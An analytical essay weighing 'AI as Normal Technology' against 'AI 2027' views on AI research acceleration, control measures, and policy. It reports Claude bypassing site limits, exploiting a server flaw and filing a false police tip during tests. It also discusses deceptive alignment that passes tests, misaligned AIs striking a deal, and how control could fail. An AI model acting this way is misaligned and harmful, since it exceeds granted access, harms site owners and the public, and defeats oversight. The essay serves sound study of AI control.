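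Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the role of automation in AI development would more likely increase gradually than jump at a single moment. Alexander agrees that there will be no jump, but notes that exponential growth is also continuous and argues that continuous change can still be dangerously fast.

The disagreement is about what limits AI self-improvement. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because external bottlenecks would remain, such as society's limits on experiments on people. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

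These bottlenecks restrict some uses of AI much more than others. A drug has to go through clinical trials no matter how capable its inventor is. But an AI laboratory that wants a better coding model needs chips, electricity and good ideas, and it can test the result on its own computers. Faster progress on such models would leave institutions less time to prepare for each new one, even if the rest of the economy adopted AI no faster than before.

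### Is the acceleration real?

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that the company had commissioned. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". If the 80% refers to the extra year of progress, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' progress in that year without AI assistance. Outsiders cannot properly check these estimates because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

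Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment strongly supports the conclusion that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but only moderately supports the conclusion that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. For progress to keep accelerating, more capable models would have to add enough research effort to make the next models better still, and this loop would have to speed up even if the laboratory's computing power did not grow.

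The pseudonymous nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of LessWrong comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which weren't yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration in late 2025. This may have been the same one-off gain from training models to reason, reaching Anthropic a year later, and such a gain would not be self-reinforcing.

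The same question arises with data from OpenAI. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed for METR the loss of 13 OpenAI models on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If these figures use natural logarithms, the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among at each step fell by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 14% a year afterwards.

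The sevenfold increase is due in large part to slow progress in the years before it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. OpenAI's progress between the two releases came almost entirely from later stages of training, which this measure doesn't cover. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted that, and concluded that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

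In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining after two years of trouble and applied two years of human research all at once. This fits the timing well. Unlike an explanation based on AI-driven research, it implies that loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog of human research runs out. Another year of data from several laboratories would help settle which explanation is right.

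### Which parts of research can AI do?

These trends don't show what AI contributes to research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) more directly tested one possible contribution, the ability to design experiments and interpret their results. Models worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model decided what to try, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so a model could not win by being a better programmer. Twenty-four human experts attempted the same problems, and the models were compared with the best human attempt at each one.

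The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much. On this measure, leading models had doubled in efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores kept improving at the old pace.

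Sherburn gave the models their problems, although choosing a good problem is part of what researchers mean by taste. Other tests suggest that AI is much weaker at finding new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training method as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved only 15% of that method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one method, so another might have given a different result.

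OpenAI's figures are similarly uneven. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

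The parts of research that AI cannot do limit how much it can speed up the whole. Suppose agents do half the work on a project ten times faster, while people do the other half at their usual speed. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would only double the speed. A speed-up like the one METR estimated at Anthropic is therefore possible while people still do much of the research. For progress to keep accelerating as Alexander expects, agents would have to take over more and more of the remaining work.

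### The authors' position in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL and placed it on a chart whose axes show how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks to that transformation. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to slow AI down because they expect nothing else to contain it. Others take the bottlenecks seriously but want to keep existing institutions as they are. The founders of STABL want to take both seriously.

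Narayanan and Kapoor no longer treat bottlenecks mainly as a reason to expect slow change. If AI speeds up drug discovery and clinical trials become the obstacle, they ask whether trials could safely be made faster. This is a sensible question, but removing bottlenecks conflicts with the hope that slow adoption will give institutions time to adapt. Shorter trials would get good drugs to patients sooner, but they would also leave less time to discover a drug's problems.

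The larger change since 2025 concerns recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor gave it one paragraph in the essay, and wrote in the guide that AI researchers were nowhere close to it. Kapoor and colleagues now put measuring progress towards it first on their research agenda. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks. They had agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

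Narayanan and Kapoor still expect human and organisational change to set the pace for society as a whole. The 2026 evidence mostly fits their forecast that automation of AI research would increase gradually, though automation has gone further than "nowhere close" suggested. How much authority laboratories give their own agents is now a practical question. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that, given the uncertainty about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

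## Can institutions limit what a capable but misaligned AI can do?

In the AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that keeping AI under human oversight and control without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. They keep this claim separate from their economic forecast, so someone who expects AI to spread quickly could still accept it.

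### Between full delegation and constant approval

Narayanan and Kapoor see a limited role both for leaving safety decisions to a model that a company has trained to behave well and for having a person approve every action. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists many controls between these extremes, most of which come from older branches of engineering.

An audit checks, before deployment or at intervals, how well a system does what it is supposed to do. Monitoring continues while the system runs and alerts a person only when its behaviour departs from what the operators expect. Least privilege, a rule from computer security, gives each user or program only the access its task requires, so an agent that books meeting rooms can read calendars but not payroll records. A circuit breaker stops operations automatically when some measure crosses a preset threshold. Stock markets adopted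 new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed. Operators can also design a system so that people can undo its actions, as with the day-long hold on payments in the earlier example.

Each of these safeguards has a weakness. An audit describes the system only as it was when audited, and a circuit breaker works only if its designers chose the right thing to measure. Some actions, such as leaking a confidential file, can't be undone. Least privilege relies less than the others on understanding the AI, because an agent without access to payroll records can't leak them, whatever its aims, unless it gets around the software that denies it access.

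AI safety research has added further methods, such as using a language model to judge another system's proposed actions or a simple, reliable system to oversee a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers came to supervise machines.

### Why would companies use these controls?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide most of the limits on misaligned AI, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth running. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads the industry on safety. Cruise moved faster, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for its lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause success in this industry. But they cite only four companies,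 and they admit it was unclear how much the aggressive approach of the fourth, Tesla, would hurt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample, social media feeds, which neither the market nor regulators did much to make safer. When a self-driving car hits someone, everyone knows whose car it was, but it is much harder to show that a feed harmed a teenager. Companies in mining, meatpacking and steamboats also competed at the expense of safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Market pressure should therefore work best on AI products whose failures people can easily trace, such as an agent that crashes a company's website, and less well on a chatbot that gives slightly bad advice to millions of people.

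Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not cover military AI. For civilian accidents, they prefer a comparison with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations, whose accidents mostly hurt the country that built them. In the AI Futures Project post, Alexander objects that the American armed forces depend on AI from civilian companies. A government afraid of falling behind militarily might therefore hesitate to regulate those companies at all, which would weaken civilian controls too.

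### Earning authority in small steps

Suppose a regulator lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of creams. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after the system issues them for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

This arrangement combines several of the essay's controls. The short list limits the harm a bad decision can do, and reviewers give up their veto only after watching the system work. Even if the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After 500 cases without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. An error rate of 0.6% may be good enough for acne cream, but it would be far too high for a drug that is fatal at the wrong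 dose.

Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations generally extend trust in small steps, as in their example of the robot that steals paperclips. They make the same argument against the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it seizes all the world's resources. They expect a system that literal to fail at minor tasks first.

Alexander's counterexample is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025, its developer released an update telling it to avoid political correctness, apparently without checking how literally it would follow the instruction. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and abused people for hours. The company took it down and later restored it, and millions of users kept using it to look up facts.

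Grok was only answering questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor could say that it failed in the kind of minor role where they expect failures to appear. But they also expect failures to have consequences. That same summer, Grok's developer, xAI, was one of the four companies that received the Defense Department contracts mentioned earlier. The department may have had good reasons, and a contract isn't the same as authority over weapons. Still, Grok's public failure did little to stop xAI from getting more consequential work.

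### When good behaviour proves little

A system could also pass the early tests through deceptive alignment, by behaving well only until it has enough power to act on different aims. Suppose a deceptive system gives itself away in one test out of every hundred, and testers always notice. Its chance of passing 500 independent tests is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so a clean record would be strong evidence against deception. But if the system can recognise tests and never slips, it will pass all 500, just as an aligned system would. A clean record then wouldn't help testers tell the two apart, however many tests of the same kind they ran.

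In the acne example, the reviewers look for honest mistakes, and there is no reason to suspect anything else of such a narrow system. The problem arises with more general systems that can work out how people supervise them. If people relax supervision after a fixed number of good results, such a system could infer how long to wait before misbehaving.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception. They call it an engineering problem because developers can work on it before and throughout deployment, and because people looking for it can examine the inside of a model, whereas a bank can't see inside a dishonest employee's mind. Better AI also helps people detect deception, and defences outside the model, such as financial controls, remain in place if they miss it.

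This answer has some force, because testers don't have to rely on behaviour alone. In the example above, any method that exposes a deceptive system more often makes the record more informative. But calling something an engineering problem doesn't show that engineers will solve it before companies rely on the solution. An AI used to detect deception may also be untrustworthy itself. In an appendix, Alexander imagines two misaligned systems, one American and one Chinese, that are supposed to defend their countries against each other but instead strike a deal.

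Alexander agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level. In the "AI 2027" scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But he doubts that it would hold against a far more capable adversary, and illustrates this with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will stop most attackers but not Mossad, which would find another way to attack.

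Alexander argues that ordinary computer security relies on the assumptions that some parts of the system are certainly friendly, that attackers have limited resources, and that no hacker will overturn the legal order. Spies can't make these assumptions, so intelligence agencies work hard to make sure their own agents aren't working for the enemy, which is their version of alignment. He would rather not have an enemy like Mossad in the first place.

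The espionage analogy is less one-sided than he suggests. Intelligence agencies vet their staff, but they also apply least privilege, giving each officer access only to the secrets the job requires, because vetting sometimes fails. The analogy therefore supports using both alignment and control rather than expecting either to be enough. How long control would last depends mostly on how much more capable the AI system is than the people and machines overseeing it, so the dispute returns to how far AI can surpass people who use AI.

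### Claude on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, provides a useful test of everyday control. It describes cases in which Anthropic's model Claude, with access to the live internet, took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that a site had placed behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in the web-fetching tool Anthropic had given it. It also submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

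The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after it was submitted.

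Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't otherwise complete its task. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic then cut off access to the live web for its internal evaluations. Anthropic also began to change Claude's training, so it responded with both control and alignment.

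The Philadelphia incident gives Narayanan and Kapoor's view some support. An ordinary spam filter, unrelated to Claude's training, stopped the false tip, and Anthropic could revoke the access it had given Claude. Stricter use of least privilege would probably have prevented the incident, since a model can practise on copies of web pages, or on live pages with form submission switched off.

Even Anthropic, which has unusual expertise in AI safety, didn't apply that precaution, and some of the limits it did set failed against a model that was only working to finish its task. The long delay also counts against the track-record argument, because a failure can't slow the expansion of a system's authority until somebody notices it. Deceptive alignment, which these cases didn't involve, would presumably be harder to find.

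### What both sides signed

Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded part of this in November 2025, in a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027". Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote the first draft. He, Kapoor and Larsen had attended a two-day workshop that July, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

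In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both groups agree that alignment is unsolved. They expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current trajectory, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". People should therefore treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also say that current AI systems must not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions.

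The passage on evaluations is in tension with the essay's confidence about deception. If tests often miss misalignment, a good test record is a weak reason to give a system more authority. The passage fits better with a stricter policy of withholding some powers however well a system has behaved. Narayanan and Kapoor can support both policies, but the stricter one protects people even if deception turns out to be hard to detect.

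The two groups also agreed that strong AGI, if developed and deployed within a decade, would not be a normal technology. They define it as AI that can learn, adapt, act and coordinate at least as well as top humans, allowing it to do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this to happen, because they think building strong AGI would take a long feedback loop with the real world as well as laboratory work, which would limit the pace.

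Kokotajlo and his "AI 2027" co-authors think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within the decade. In the Asterisk statement, Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. The "AI 2027" group expects controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think those controls will continue to help. The statement's ban on autonomous control covers only current systems. In a footnote, the group allows that people might one day hand important decisions to AI whose alignment or control has been rigorously demonstrated. The statement includes no agreed test for whether an AI meets that condition.

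### Speculative risks

Disagreement about future AI makes it hard to decide what governments should do now. Narayanan and Kapoor begin by separating two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already set, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. But when an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the uncertainty is mostly about events that have not yet happened, so more observation is unlikely to resolve it.

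Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might be zero and research could show whether it is. An impact by the asteroid YR4 was one such risk. They think catastrophic misalignment is another, because it rests on assumptions about AI systems that researchers can investigate. They also object to basing policy on estimates of its probability, because forecasters have neither comparable past cases, as insurers do for car accidents, nor a precise model, as poker players do for calculating odds.

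Alexander rejects the distinction. He argues that someone with complete foreknowledge would put the risk of nuclear war at either 0% or 100% too. Forecasters on Metaculus also disagree widely about that risk. A quarter gave less than a 16% chance of nuclear war before 2050, and another quarter gave more than 40%. Alexander adds that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously some risks that nobody has a precise model of either, such as the erosion of social trust.

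Alexander's more practical objection draws on COVID-19. In March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a split between people who extrapolated the growth in cases and people who thought very bad outcomes were usually unlikely. The second group could point out that predicting a global pandemic still required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as well elsewhere as it had in China. Alexander thinks governments should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for proof.

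The asteroid and the virus differ mainly in how much harm waiting does. Astronomers had seven years to measure the path of the asteroid YR4, which would not become more dangerous in the meantime. If infections double every three days, a government that waits 15 days for better evidence will face 32 times as many. Whether misalignment is more like the asteroid or the virus depends on how fast AI gains capability and authority, and on whether research can determine the danger in time. That is doubtful if AI systems hide their aims, because doing so would also distort the research.

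Alexander may read too much into the label, though. He acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly tell policymakers to ignore speculative risks. They want more research on those risks, and they recommend preparations that would also help if their own view turned out to be wrong.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor favor a policy they call resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and respond to harms that nobody can foresee in detail. It includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reporting and help for the people who defend computer networks. Most of these measures are useful whatever happens to AI, and Alexander supports several of them. The disputed measures are those that spread AI more widely, such as encouraging competition and the release of open models. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that these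 could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Nonproliferation would restrict who can build or obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce this for long, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would create new dangers. If thousands of products relied on one company's model, a single flaw could expose them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. Few people outside the permitted companies could study the models closely enough to find such flaws.

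Alexander questions whether wider access helps governments to respond. He asks whether a sudden need to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups would be easier to meet with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. He also says that most serious proposals restrict large companies or rely on treaties between countries, and leave open-source projects alone. Concentration can make it easier to respond to an emergency, as in the bank example, but it can also make the emergency worse, as in the Windows example. Which effect matters more will probably depend on whether the danger comes from a few exceptionally capable systems or from many ordinary ones.

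A government could also intervene earlier, without restricting who may build AI. It could require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading laboratories, and block any training it considered too risky. Narayanan and Kapoor favour much of the openness that the assessments and testing would bring. The power to block training is harder to reconcile with their view, because it would stop a model before anyone had deployed it, and officials would have to judge the danger of a system that didn't yet exist. But it could prevent a laboratory from creating a dangerous model and running it on its own servers, where few of the essay's outside controls would apply.
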